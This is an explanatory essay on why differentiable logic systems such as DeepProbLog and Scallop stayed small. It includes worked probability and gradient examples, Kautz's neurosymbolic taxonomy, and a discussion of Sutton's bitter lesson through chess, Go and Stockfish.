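# Why differentiable logic stayed small: the bitter lesson against the neurosymbolic account

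## What differentiable logic is and the explanations for why it stayed small

Differentiable logic is a family of AI methods that let a neural network learn through a set of logical rules. Instead of treating each statement as true or false, as an ordinary logic program does, a differentiable one gives it a number between 0 and 1, either a probability or a degree of truth. It computes the numbers for its conclusions with arithmetic that has a derivative, which allows the standard method for training neural networks to work through the rules. Differentiable logic is one kind of neurosymbolic AI, a wider field that combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or search.

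Most of the well-known differentiable logic systems date from 2017 to 2023. They did well on small benchmarks, but nobody has turned one into a general-purpose system. Over the same years, large neural networks without built-in logic became general-purpose, and researchers disagree about why differentiable logic did not.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. In training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the known answer for each example, and calculus gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This method needs a useful derivative at each stage of the calculation from the weights to the loss, and ordinary logic does not have one. If a program counts a statement as true whenever its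 score exceeds 0.5, then moving the score from 0.80 to 0.81 does not change the result, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose an image contains four points, a, b, c and d, and drawn lines join some of them. A network looks at the image and scores four possible edges: 0.9 for a-b, 0.8 for b-d, 0.5 for a-c and 0.6 for c-d. These scored edges are the facts. A person supplies two rules that define a path:

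```
path(X, Y)  if  edge(X, Y)
path(X, Y)  if  path(X, Z) and edge(Z, Y)
```

An edge is a path, and adding an edge to the end of a path makes a longer path. A proof is one set of facts and rule applications that derives a conclusion, and there are two proofs of path(a,d), the claim that a path leads from a to d. If the edges are independent of one another, the proof through b has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the proof through c has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The conclusion fails only if both proofs fail, which has probability 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.196, so the exact probability of path(a,d) is 1 - 0.196 = 0.804.

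*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses a more general definition, based on the "possible worlds" of probabilistic logic. Each of the four edges is either present or absent, which makes 16 worlds. A world's probability is the product of one factor per edge: the edge's probability if it is present, or one minus that if it is absent. The world with only a-b and b-d has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.144. Adding the probabilities of all the worlds that contain a path from a to d gives 0.804 again. The definition also covers programs whose proofs overlap, where multiplying the proofs' failure probabilities would give the wrong answer.

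Now for the gradient. Let ab stand for the score of edge a-b, and so on. Then

P = 1 - (1 - ab × bd) × (1 - ac × cd)

With the other three scores fixed, the derivative of P with respect to bd is ab × (1 - ac × cd) = 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, so raising the score of b-d from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the answer by 0.0063. The derivative with respect to cd is ac × (1 - ab × bd) = 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. Edge c-d matters less because a-c, the other edge on its path, is doubtful and a path through b probably exists anyway.

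Suppose a person has given the image only one label, "yes, a and d are connected". A common loss is -ln P for a "yes" label and -ln(1 - P) for a "no". The chain rule then multiplies each derivative by -1/0.804 for a "yes" or by 1/0.196 for a "no".

| Edge | Score | Derivative of P | Loss gradient if the label is "yes" | Loss gradient if the label is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-b | 0.9 | 0.56 | -0.70 | 2.86 |
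| b-d | 0.8 | 0.63 | -0.78 | 3.21 |
| a-c | 0.5 | 0.168 | -0.21 | 0.86 |
| c-d | 0.6 | 0.14 | -0.17 | 0.71 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a "yes" raises all four scores and a "no" lowers them. The change is much larger after a "no", because the program had given the wrong answer a probability of 80%. Backpropagation then uses these gradients to adjust the network's weights. After many images, the network gets better at detecting edges, even though nobody labeled the edges.

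The signal is indirect, though, and can train the network to output the wrong symbols. If the line in the image runs through c, a "yes" label still rewards b-d four and a half times as much as c-d. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found that trained networks output symbols that were not in the input but led the program to the right answer. They called this "symbol hallucination".

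Some systems use degrees of truth instead of probabilities, taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". In the example, each proof takes the value of its weakest edge, which gives 0.8 and 0.5, and path(a,d) takes the higher of the two, 0.8. This takes very little compute, but only b-d receives a gradient, so the other three edges get no training signal from this image.

### The main systems

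*End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced neural theorem provers, which work backwards from a question to the facts that would answer it. They compare symbols by the distance between learned vectors, so a rule about "grandfatherOf" can also apply to "grandpaOf". Differentiable inductive logic programming learns the rules themselves. The system in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) generates many candidate rules from a template and uses gradient descent to choose which to use. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, an existing probabilistic logic language, by letting neural networks supply some of its probabilities. Logic Tensor Networks leave the logic out of the network's structure. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) describes them as turning logical statements into real-valued constraints in the loss function.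 *Scallop* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that uses the database language Datalog and saves time by keeping only the most probable proofs of each conclusion.

### What the benchmarks ask

The same few tasks recur across this literature. Most are structured like the four-edge example, in which a network processes the raw input, a short program infers the final answer from the network's output, and only that answer is labeled.

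In Sum5, the input is five handwritten digits and the label is their total. The program is simple addition, but the network has to learn what each digit looks like from these totals, and a total such as 23 fits many combinations of digits. Even with two digits, a total of 10 has nine proofs, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1.

HWF (handwritten formulas) also includes the signs for plus, minus, times and divide. The input is a row of one to seven symbols, such as 1 + 3 ÷ 5, and the label is its value, here 1.6. The program has to parse the row by the usual rules of precedence before it can calculate the value.

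CLUTRR consists of short stories about families. A story might mention that Anna's brother Tom took his daughter Mia to the beach, and the question is how Mia is related to Anna. No sentence gives the answer. A language model extracts the stated relations, and the program composes them to conclude that Mia is Anna's niece, because she is Anna's brother's daughter. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hardest problems in the test set need a chain of ten relations.

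Pathfinder is a full-size version of the worked example. Each image shows two dots among curved, dashed lines, and the task is to determine whether a dashed line connects the dots. Biberstein and colleagues lay a grid over the image, use a network to score the edges between neighbouring cells, and apply a path rule like the one above. The images are 32 by 32 pixels in the easier version and 128 by 128 in the harder one.

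### In what sense it stayed small

The programs are short, and people write them by hand. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) lists programs of 2 to 51 lines for a test suite of eight applications, with separate rules for each kind of task. A network that has learned to add digits through one program cannot answer questions about families until somebody writes another program.

Some systems learn rules, but within tight limits. Neural theorem provers need to be given a maximum proof depth and the general shape of each rule, such as "r holds between X and Y if s holds between X and Z and t between Z and Y". Evans and Grefenstette name memory as the major limitation of their system. It restricted them to relations with at most two arguments and narrowed the range of problems they could test. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) still write that rule-learning approaches "struggle to scale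 to noisy and probabilistic settings", and they test their own system on classical benchmarks, synthetic data and some large knowledge bases.

Differentiable logic has practical uses, although it stayed small. In *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe uses in security analysis, bioinformatics and healthcare. In one of their projects, 1,832 captioned videos were enough to noticeably improve how well existing vision models recognised objects and the relations between them. A programmer still had to choose the symbols and write the rules that check a video against its caption. The same tutorial lists tasks where Scallop has little to offer, such as writing text with a particular tone, because nobody can say what the logical part of the task would be. It also describes sending learning signals from such a program into a large language model as an open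 problem.

Perhaps the bluntest judgement comes from inside the field. Stein and colleagues, including Mayur Naik, who helped to design Scallop, write that the challenges of neurosymbolic training limit it to "simplistic problems". Their position paper recommends prompting a large pretrained model to extract the symbols, then passing them to an ordinary program, with no training through the logic. They are arguing for this alternative, but they are also well placed to know the limits of the older method.

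### Three explanations

The general-methods explanation starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods which exploit growing computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. On this view, built-in knowledge brings quick gains but later holds progress back. In differentiable logic, the rules are the built-in knowledge. More computation can train a better edge detector for the path rule, but it does not produce the next rule. Scallop's maze-playing program shows the early advantage. It needed 50 practice games where a purely neural player needed 50,000, but as Li, Huang and Naik point out, only their program contained the rules of the game.

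Differentiable logic is arguably not just another hand-built expert system, because its logic engine is general and a system can learn the rules. But the systems that learn their rules have not grown large either, and that still needs an explanation.

The circumstance explanation is that differentiable logic lost because chips, software, money and talent went to neural networks. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit the large, regular matrix calculations of a neural network, and companies and universities spent years tuning software for them. In 2023, Scallop still ran all its logic on ordinary processors. Two years later, Biberstein and colleagues presented Lobster as the first framework to use GPUs to speed up this kind of programming. If the basic engineering came that late, the record so far may be poor evidence of what the approach could do with proper support.

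This explanation fits with a broader defence of neurosymbolic AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues against the view that "scaling is all you need" and calls neurosymbolic approaches the most promising path to systems that reason robustly. But this claim is about the whole field. Someone could accept it and still regard differentiable logic as a dead end, because there are many other ways to combine a network with symbols.

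The intrinsic-cost explanation concerns the inference itself, which becomes difficult when proofs overlap. The two proofs in the four-edge example share no edge, but those in a small example from Manhaeve and colleagues share a fact. Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it. Either a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off the alarm, and she hears it with probability 0.5. The two proofs have probabilities 0.05 and 0.10, and treating them as independent gives 1 - 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. The true value is 0.5 × (1 - 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14, because both proofs depend on Mary hearing the alarm. An exact method has to keep track of every such overlap. Huang and colleagues note that the number of proofs can grow exponentially with the number of input facts, and that the counting step belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. *Learning Reasoning Strategies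 in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) describes a related difficulty in neural theorem provers, which enumerate all possible proof paths for a query.

If this is the main reason, differentiable logic would have stayed small with any budget, and it would have done so even if Sutton were wrong about everything else. The three explanations lead one to expect different things from the evidence:

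| Evidence | General-methods explanation | Circumstance explanation | Intrinsic-cost explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware for logic | Existing programs train faster, but each new task still needs its own rules | New kinds of task come within reach and the gap to neural networks narrows | Somewhat larger problems become feasible, and then the cost climbs out of reach again |
| Larger neural models | They catch up with logic-trained systems on those systems' own benchmarks, then pass them | They improve because of the investment in them; differentiable logic with similar backing would improve too | Nothing in particular, since exact inference costs as much as before |
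| Better funding | Well-funded projects level off as well | Well-funded projects grow into broader systems | Money buys better approximations but not cheap exact inference |
| Deployed systems | General learned models do most of the work, and hand-built knowledge shrinks | Differentiable logic turns up where somebody has paid for the engineering | Logic runs as an ordinary program on definite symbols, outside the training loop |

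The hardware row is the easiest to make precise. Suppose the cost of a problem doubles with every fact added to it. A machine 100 times faster can then handle six more facts, since 2 to the sixth power is 64 and 2 to the seventh is 128. If the cost grows only in proportion to the number of facts, the same machine can handle a problem 100 times as large. How much faster hardware helps therefore depends on how cost grows on realistic problems, where approximations are available, and not only on the worst case.

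A deployed language model that calls a programming-language interpreter is not a counterexample to the bitter lesson. The interpreter is symbolic, but it contains no knowledge of chemistry or family trees, and Sutton counts search as one of the two great general methods. A much better counterexample would be a product that depended on a large body of hand-written rules about its subject and kept its lead as neural models grew.

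All three explanations can be true together, and there is some reason to think they are connected. Hand-written rules keep the search for proofs manageable, but they put human knowledge into the system. Learning the rules instead removes that knowledge, but the system must then evaluate many candidate rules at once, which made Evans and Grefenstette's system run out of memory. The effects of computational demands and circumstance are also hard to separate. A method that is slow on small problems attracts few engineers to speed it up, so it stays slow. Low funding could have kept differentiable logic small, or it could have been funders' response to disappointing results.

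## Kautz's six ways of combining neural networks and symbols

Differentiable logic is one way to combine a neural network with symbols, and most of the others never send a gradient through a logical rule. The computer scientist Henry Kautz drew up the best-known list of these combinations for a lecture at the AAAI conference in New York in February 2020. *AI Magazine* printed the lecture in 2022. The slides for another version of the talk, *The Third AI Summer* (Kautz, 2021), list six types.

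### The six types

Type 1 is a neural network whose inputs and outputs are symbols. A translation system, for example, converts words to vectors of numbers, does all its processing on the vectors and converts the result back to words. Kautz calls this the standard operating procedure of deep learning.

In type 2, a symbolic solver calls a network as a subroutine. Kautz's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its tree search works through possible moves and replies, and a network estimates how good each position is.

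In type 3, a network passes its output to a symbolic reasoner. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (2019), for example, answers questions about pictures. Its network identifies the objects, and a program then works out answers such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Its first author, Jiayuan Mao, said in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) that a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this kind of task, while Mao's approach reaches 92% with 1% as many.

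In type 4, the rules become training data. A rule "A gives B" becomes a training pair, with A as the input and B as the output. Kautz's example is a network that Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained to solve problems in symbolic mathematics. One rule of integration turns xⁿ into xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1), and the training data includes many problems and answers that fit it. After training, only the network remains, and Kautz points out that its answers aren't guaranteed to be correct. This rule, for instance, fails at n = -1, where it would divide by zero and the right answer is ln x. An ordinary program can test for the exception, but a network trained on few examples of it may follow the usual pattern anyway.

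In type 5, the rules serve as templates for structures inside the network, and Kautz's main example is Logic Tensor Networks. The system computes how true P and A are, and scores the rule "if P then A" as the larger of 1 - P and A. For the rule that smoking causes cancer, if the system assigns 0.9 to "Ann smokes" and 0.3 to "Ann has cancer", the score is max(0.1, 0.3) = 0.3, and training increases it by raising the estimate that Ann has cancer. In the designers' demonstration, the smoking habits of all 14 people are known, but cancer records exist for only eight, and the system fills in the rest. Because the values are degrees of truth, the system can keep the rule while accepting that some smokers don't get cancer.

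In type 6, the neural network controls the system and calls a symbolic engine. In Kautz's example of a mouse in a maze, the mouse's neural network outputs the command Go_To(Cheese). The engine searches for a route and returns instructions such as "forward 1, turn left, forward 3", which the network has learned to follow.

### Where differentiable logic fits

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb put DeepProbLog in type 3 and Logic Tensor Networks in type 5. Like DeepProbLog, Scallop uses a network to supply facts to a program, so it also belongs in type 3.

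| Type | Kautz's notation | Arrangement | Example | Does training send a gradient through the logic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | symbolic Neuro symbolic | Network with symbols at both ends | Machine translation | There is no separate logic |
| 2 | Symbolic[Neuro] | Solver calls a network | AlphaGo | No |
| 3 | Neuro ; Symbolic | Network feeds a reasoner | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | In some systems |
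| 4 | Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Network learns from symbolic examples | Lample and Charton's mathematics network | No |
| 5 | Neuro_Symbolic | Rules shape the network | Logic Tensor Networks | Yes |
| 6 | Neuro[Symbolic] | Network calls a solver | Mouse in a maze | No |

The failure of differentiable logic to grow does not by itself mean that all six types failed. AlphaGo did not need differentiable rules of Go, and the mouse does not need a differentiable route planner. Defenders of differentiable logic likewise cannot cite a language model that does well by calling a solver as evidence that DeepProbLog or Scallop would have grown with better chips and more money.

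Kautz's scheme sorts systems by which component calls or feeds which, and mostly leaves open how the network learns. The last column of the table is not part of the scheme. Type 3 includes both DeepProbLog and a prompted model with a program, the alternative that Stein and colleagues recommend. In both, a network feeds a reasoner, but no gradient passes through the prompted model's program. Explaining why differentiable logic stayed small requires distinguishing the two, which the type number does not do.

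Type 5 has a similar complication, because Kautz describes its rules as structure within the network, whereas d'Avila Garcez and Lamb place them in the loss function. Both descriptions can fit the same system. For example, the calculation max(1 - P, A) is a small piece of network on top of the part that learns, and its result goes into the loss.

Researchers had used type 5 to encode hierarchies, such as which things are parts of which, but Kautz listed "true combinatorial reasoning by cases" as an open question. In the printed lecture he wrote that he knew of no type 5 work on disjunctive rules, which have an "or" in their conclusion and would allow such reasoning. Suppose a burglar must have come in through either the door or the window, with equal chances, and entering by either one sets off an alarm. Reasoning by cases, we can conclude that an alarm certainly rang, because one would have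 rung either way. A system that computes "or" as the maximum gives the door 0.5 and the window 0.5, so it gives the alarm only 0.5.

DeepProbLog avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of the possible worlds, so 0.5 + 0.5 gives the correct answer of 1. But each further "either-or" can double the number of worlds, which is the growth in computation that the intrinsic-cost explanation describes. The gap that Kautz identified is therefore a weakness of one branch of differentiable logic, and the other branch fills it by using more computation.

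### Why Kautz preferred a network that calls a solver

Kautz's favourite was type 6. He had worked on solvers since the early 1990s, when he and Bart Selman showed how to turn planning problems into logical formulas, and he wanted AI systems to have the full power of these programs. His main example was a proof about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a solver to prove that the whole numbers cannot be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

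In his design, the neural network has an "attention schema", an internal model of what it is attending to. When its attention to a concept becomes very high, a decoder turns the concept into a symbol, and if the symbol is a goal, a solver starts working on it. In practice, this is a trained agent with one action that starts a solver, alongside ordinary actions such as turning left. Kautz considered keeping vectors in the schema, as some of Yoshua Bengio's work suggested, but chose symbols because efficient constraint solvers work on symbols.

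He meant it for expert reasoning, not common sense, and thought it probably could not be extended to reasoning by similarity. He called it "a step toward superintelligence, not human intelligence".

Kautz himself raised the objection that an ordinary solver has no gradient, so the network cannot learn through backpropagation how to call it better. He replied that nobody would want to "back propagate through a trillion inference steps anyway", and that the network could learn from the solver's inputs and outputs by other optimization methods.

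Suppose the mouse finds the cheese 90% of the time when it calls the route planner and 20% of the time when it does not. If it calls the planner with probability p, its overall success rate is 0.9p + 0.2(1 - p), which rises by 0.007 for every percentage point added to p. A training algorithm can estimate this increase from a record of successes and failures, then adjust the network to call the planner more often, without having to look inside the planner.

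The drawback is a less precise training signal. In the four-edge example, the differentiable program could compute each edge's contribution to the answer from one labeled image. A system that learns by trial and error gets feedback only on whether the answer was right, so it needs many attempts to discover which edge mattered. Kautz's method therefore needs more trials but leaves the solver unchanged. It suits tasks where trials are easy to run and the solver's work is long, but it is a poor choice when the program is short and examples are scarce, and much of the case for differentiable logic rests on tasks of that second kind.

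Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a broader criticism. According to Scientific American, he said that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with neural-network learning. If he meant that definite symbols block gradients, the criticism applies only to systems that have to learn through their solver, not to the whole field. Differentiable logic avoids the problem by softening the symbols, and Kautz avoids it by sending the learning signal around them. AlphaGo's networks do not face it because they learned from games.

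Sutton made a different complaint, telling the same reporter that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection applies much more to hand-written rules than to the general solver in Kautz's design.

Kautz is still pursuing the idea. His University of Virginia page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, says he aims to equip large language models with formal reasoning tools, and lists a 2025 article for *AI Magazine* called "Tools Are All You Need". The title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models. Others have built similar systems. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes training a language model to use a logic-programming language, and Szeider connects language models to formal solvers that they can call repeatedly.

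Whether such systems are type 6 depends on whose description one uses. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb call type 6 "a fully-integrated system", and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats it as a theoretical ideal that, by Kautz's account, no existing framework had reached. Kautz's own diagram shows less integration, with the solver and the network in separate boxes and a decoder and an encoder between them. This is similar to a language model that writes a query and reads the result.

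### How well the categories hold up

Large language models take in text and put out text, so they are all type 1 systems. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb acknowledged that some would call this category "a stretch". Including it also makes the field look bigger. Sarker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 43 papers from five leading AI conferences and put 13 of them in type 1. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022), 25 of 59 were type 1.

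The claim that "neurosymbolic AI won" can therefore be empty. If type 1 counts, the claim became true as soon as language models succeeded, and no experiment could have refuted it. Scientific American reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent advocate of neurosymbolic AI, presents the dispute over symbols as now going his way. Testing that would require specifying the type and the comparison, for example whether a language model with a solver outperforms the same model without one.

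Papers are also hard to sort into the types. Saker and colleagues found the sorting "not straightforward at all" and placed two papers in two categories each. They placed no papers in the category for a network that calls a symbolic engine, which Kautz had meant as a goal for future research. In *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) complain that the types are too fine, that Kautz explains some of them only superficially, and that several names sound the same when spoken.

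Papers even number the categories differently. Saker and colleagues, working from a recording of the 2020 lecture, list five categories and omit the one for rules that shape the network. *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2020), which also reports on that lecture, lists all six. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) uses "type 5" for symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine, which is usually numbered type 6.

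Some of the disputed cases are differentiable logic systems. Course slides from Arizona State University, *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies*, put differentiable inductive logic programming, Evans and Grefenstette's rule-learning method, in type 4 with systems that merely train on symbolic examples. The slides also raise the question of whether type 6 is just a special case of type 3. A type 3 network always passes its output to the reasoner, while a type 6 network controls when the reasoner runs, but a language model that calls a solver on every question would blur this distinction.

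Later classifications have fewer categories, or none. Renkhoff and colleagues describe a scheme by Yu and colleagues with three groups: learning that helps reasoning, reasoning that helps learning, and systems that do both. Their example is a safety shield, a symbolic program that replaces a network's unsafe actions with safe ones. The system belongs to the third group if the network receives feedback about the replacement, and to the first if it doesn't. This scheme distinguishes systems by whether the logic sends anything back to the network, but not by whether it sends a gradient or a simple report. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, under which a system must combine logic with "beliefs", meaning weights such as probabilities. DeepProbLog clearly passes, while a plain language model presumably fails because it has no separate logic to attach the weights to.

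One proposal from 2026 narrows the field and another widens it. Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, excludes systems made of separate interacting modules, on the grounds that nearly all complex AI is now built that way. Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog remain, both in a class of systems that can translate between neural and symbolic representations in either direction. This puts Kautz's types 3 and 5 together. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, replace types with four sliding scales, for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The scales cover AlphaGo, language models that use tools, and neural networks with physics equations built into their training.

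The 17 authors, who include designers of both Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog, argue that neurosymbolic AI is "not a niche approach". They are right under a definition that broad, but their main examples of success are the Alpha systems and tool-using language models, whose solvers and tools don't need a gradient.

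## The historical argument: chess, Go, speech and vision

Both sides of the dispute use the Alpha systems as evidence. Sutton cites computer Go to argue that AI does best when people build in as little of their own knowledge as possible. His 2019 essay combines a premise about the falling cost of computation, a claim about which methods benefit from it, and four historical contests between AI methods.

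Sutton's argument assumes that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If the price halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. A method that turns computation into performance therefore improves every time the price falls, while a hand-written rule improves a program only once. Sutton writes that most researchers instead work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system.

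Sutton names two methods of this kind, search and learning. On a faster computer, a search program can examine more moves and a learning program can train on more examples. He argues that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back, partly because it tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to run at scale. Researchers also grow attached to their approach, and working on it leaves them less time for search and learning.

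Sutton grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". Cheaper computation therefore doesn't guarantee that methods with built-in knowledge will do worse, and his case that they do worse in practice rests on the histories of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

### The four contests

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Sutton credits the win to massive, deep search, and says it dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine had 480 special-purpose chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches.

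But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. It scored positions on more than 8,000 features, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king. The version that lost to Kasparov in 1996 had 216 chips and about 6,400 features. Before the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they considered the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who has examined Sutton's essay, points to a feature that the builders considered critical in the second game. It dealt with rooks whose path is blocked by a pawn that may soon capture something. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, and we can't tell from the match whether it won because of the extra search or the extra knowledge.

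A later chess match is clearer evidence. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program that evaluated positions with a formula experts had written and tuned by hand. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because it had used a large amount of computation in training to learn which positions were worth examining.

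Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, 20 years after chess. However, *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Go as so subtle that nobody found successful hand-written heuristics, so methods built on human knowledge had less of an early lead than in chess. AlphaGo first learned from human games, which AlphaGo Zero replaced with self-play. AlphaGo Zero still used the rules, a tree search and the symmetries of the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so each position could serve as eight training examples. AlphaZero didn't use the symmetries, yet it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The programs differed in other ways too, but AlphaZero evidently didn't need the symmetries.

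DARPA, a US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition contest in the 1970s. By Sutton's account, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. These methods used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states and estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce each sound. People still had to choose the states, typically by listing the phonemes in each word. Sutton names no systems and gives no error rates, so this is the hardest of the four contests to assess.

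Early computer vision systems looked for features that researchers had defined, such as edges. Neural networks now learn their own features and perform much better. Sutton acknowledges that they keep some built-in ideas, mainly convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so one that has learned to recognise a cat's ear in one corner can recognise it anywhere.

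### Did the human knowledge disappear or move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that deep learning had moved human ingenuity into designing the convolution, choosing the architecture and training regime, and putting what people want the system to learn into the labels. Without convolution, Brooks wrote, a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

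Brooks's other main example was a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in different kinds of light. Someone could build that ability into the network or collect enough labeled images to teach it, and Brooks saw the second option as "just as much building knowledge in" as the first.

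Sutton has since answered part of this objection. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. Convolution fits that description. The same method works for faces, road signs and X-rays, while a rule for combining family relations helps only with questions about families. But distinguishing general methods from knowledge of a subject doesn't answer Brooks's point about labels, since a new task often needs new labels.

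Brooks also wanted to count the total cost of a system, including electricity and design work. He noted that chips were improving more slowly than before. Nielsen accepted the slowdown but guessed that computation per dollar might still grow a millionfold over the next few decades. He also expected many organisations to become willing to spend millions of dollars training a network.

Spending also rose. In a 2026 article for Econlib, an economist wrote that private US investment in AI could exceed $100 billion a year, and that nobody can see whether a method scales until somebody pays for the computation. This brings the bitter lesson closer to the circumstance explanation, because investors who buy more computation decide which methods get it, whereas a fall in its price can benefit every method. The chips may also have suited some methods better than others, a possibility researchers call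 the hardware lottery.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. He describes a system's abilities as a function of its built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, together with its experience. A true blank slate would have minimal algorithms and no built-in representations or knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, the convolution and the symmetries.

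Marcus contrasted AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had much less built-in structure. He inferred that the Atari system could not have matched AlphaGo at Go, so the extra structure must have contributed to AlphaGo's success. This is plausible, but he had no experiment to cite. The table includes MuZero, a later DeepMind system.

| System | Learned from or consulted human games | Hand-written features | Rules of the game | Tree search |
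|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Yes | Yes | Supplied | Supplied |
| Atari system (2015) | No | No | Not supplied | None |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Supplied | Supplied |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Supplied | Supplied |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Supplied | Supplied |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | Mostly learned | Supplied |

Marcus had expected a system for both board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had. MuZero counts against this. As Nielsen notes, it played Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. It learned to predict the results of its moves, so its search no longer needed the rules, although DeepMind still gave it the legal moves in the current position.

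Every board-game system kept tree search, which supports Marcus's narrower point that none of them was a blank slate. This is not much of a problem for Sutton, who regards search as a general method. The rules supplied to AlphaZero defined the game but included no strategy for winning.

### Stockfish and satisfiability solvers

Stockfish has improved greatly since it lost to AlphaZero and now dominates computer chess tournaments. Scientific American mentions Stockfish as an example of what critics think Sutton overlooks, because the program combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

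Stockfish's development supports Sutton on one point, though. A neural network outperformed chess knowledge that experts had refined for years, while search, one of Sutton's two general methods, survived. In August 2020 the developers added the network to score positions and kept the existing search, as the project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. They also kept the hand-written evaluation until August 2023, when they deleted it from the code. Version 16.1, released in 2024, evaluated positions only with neural networks. A passage from the project's documentation, reproduced in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 81% of the points.

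The rest of the record is less favourable to him. In Stockfish 18, the developers gave the network new inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and report that its evaluations became more accurate as a result. A person chose those inputs, although a network could in principle work out the threats from the positions of the pieces.

Stockfish has also kept beating Leela Chess Zero, a more general open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The Stockfish team reports that Leela was Stockfish's opponent in most major finals. But Stockfish's developers train its networks on Leela's evaluations of more than 100 billion positions, so part of Stockfish's strength comes from Leela.

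Satisfiability solvers are entirely symbolic and have scaled very well. A solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Kautz's example, the proof about Pythagorean triples, comes from *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016), which showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups with no complete triple in either, but that adding 7,825 makes this impossible.

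In every valid grouping of the smaller set, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, because

5180² + 5865² = 625² + 7800² = 7825²

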